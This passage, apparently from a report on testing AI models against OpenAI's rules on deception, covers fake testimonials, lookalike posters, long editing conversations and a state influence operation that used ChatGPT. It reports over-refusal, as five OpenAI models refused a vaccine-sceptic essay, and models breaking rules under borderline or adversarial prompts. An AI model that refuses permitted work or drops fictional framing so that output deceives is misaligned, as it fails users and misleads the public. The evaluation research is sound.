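Some disagreements come from ambiguity in the rule. For example, OpenAI's rules leave open whether a composite of three real tenants is a fake testimonial, so it would be unfair to count either answer as a failure.

Disagreement between models can help find such cases. Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and compared the answers of twelve models. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document. On the requests where these models disagreed most, all five failed this check 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If models give very different answers and every answer breaks some part of the document, its parts probably conflict.

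Agreement between models doesn't prove that a rule is clear, though. Models from one company share much of their training, so they can easily share an over-refusal. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues think contradicts OpenAI's principle that models should present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion.

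Testers can also introduce confusion. Rhodes and Singer had software extract each rule from a document to create test questions, and they found that this tends to drop qualifications, which inflates the measured violations. OpenAI's likeness clause could easily be distorted this way. Without the words about confusing authenticity, it would forbid every cartoon of a politician, and a model that drew one would fail the test while obeying the actual rule.

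Before the test begins, researchers should have several people read each request alongside the full rule. If the readers can't agree on whether the rule allows a request, it should go in a separate group for unclear cases. The company could use the results for that group to identify sentences in the rule to rewrite.

### Testing for lookalikes

Matched pairs don't work for the lookalike poster in item D. The request may not mention anyone, so the researchers have to examine the picture. Norden told Hendrix that image tools sometimes added real officials to pictures when his team hadn't asked for them.

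Face-matching software can first compare the poster with photographs of volunteers and well-known politicians, but people who know the person should make the final judgement. Researchers could show the poster to 40 of the tenant leader's neighbours and ask whether the woman reminds them of anyone, without suggesting a name. They should show another 40 neighbours a picture of a different woman of similar age with a megaphone, because some people will think of the tenant leader whenever they see a megaphone.

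If 12 neighbours name her after seeing the poster and two after seeing the other picture, the resemblance accounts for a difference of about 25 percentage points. Someone still has to decide, preferably before the test, how large the difference must be for the poster to count as a lookalike.

Chance resemblances to one particular person are presumably rare, so researchers may need thousands of pictures to find any. Checking each picture against a few hundred volunteers could reduce that number. Requests that describe a role in a real place, such as a council member at a named city hall, are the most useful to test, since a model may depict the person who actually holds the role.

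### Long conversations and many requests

Campaign staff rarely get a finished page from one request. They ask for a draft, then have the assistant make the character older, change the tone and cut the text to fit the layout. The first draft may correctly begin with "Imagine a nurse called Rosa", but the assistant may drop those words by the tenth revision, even if nobody intends to deceive. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among the things OpenAI's test doesn't yet cover.

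Researchers could write matched versions of ordinary editing conversations, one about a real nurse and one about an invented nurse. They could grade the text after every revision and record when the assistant first broke the rule. Each conversation should count once in the statistical analysis, because revisions of the same page aren't independent tests.

Rhodes and Singer offer a rough guide to what such a test might find, although they used separate prompts rather than conversations. They tested each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial prompt. The two Claude models followed 59% and 58% of the rules at all four levels, and GPT-4o followed 28%. A test with only direct requests would have made all three models look more dependable than they were.

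Some deception is visible only across many conversations. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation. A request for a reporter's biography may look harmless, so a test that grades one answer at a time might well pass the response.

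Outsiders can't easily measure how often a company catches such operations, because they can't see its user accounts or know how many operations it missed. They need either access or a commitment from the company. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that X and xAI committed to quarterly reports and annual independent audits after Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that they had lacked valid consent for generating sexualised deepfakes. The commissioner reserved judgement on whether these measures would work. The finding was about real people's consent, so the audits may never cover an invented person like Rosa.
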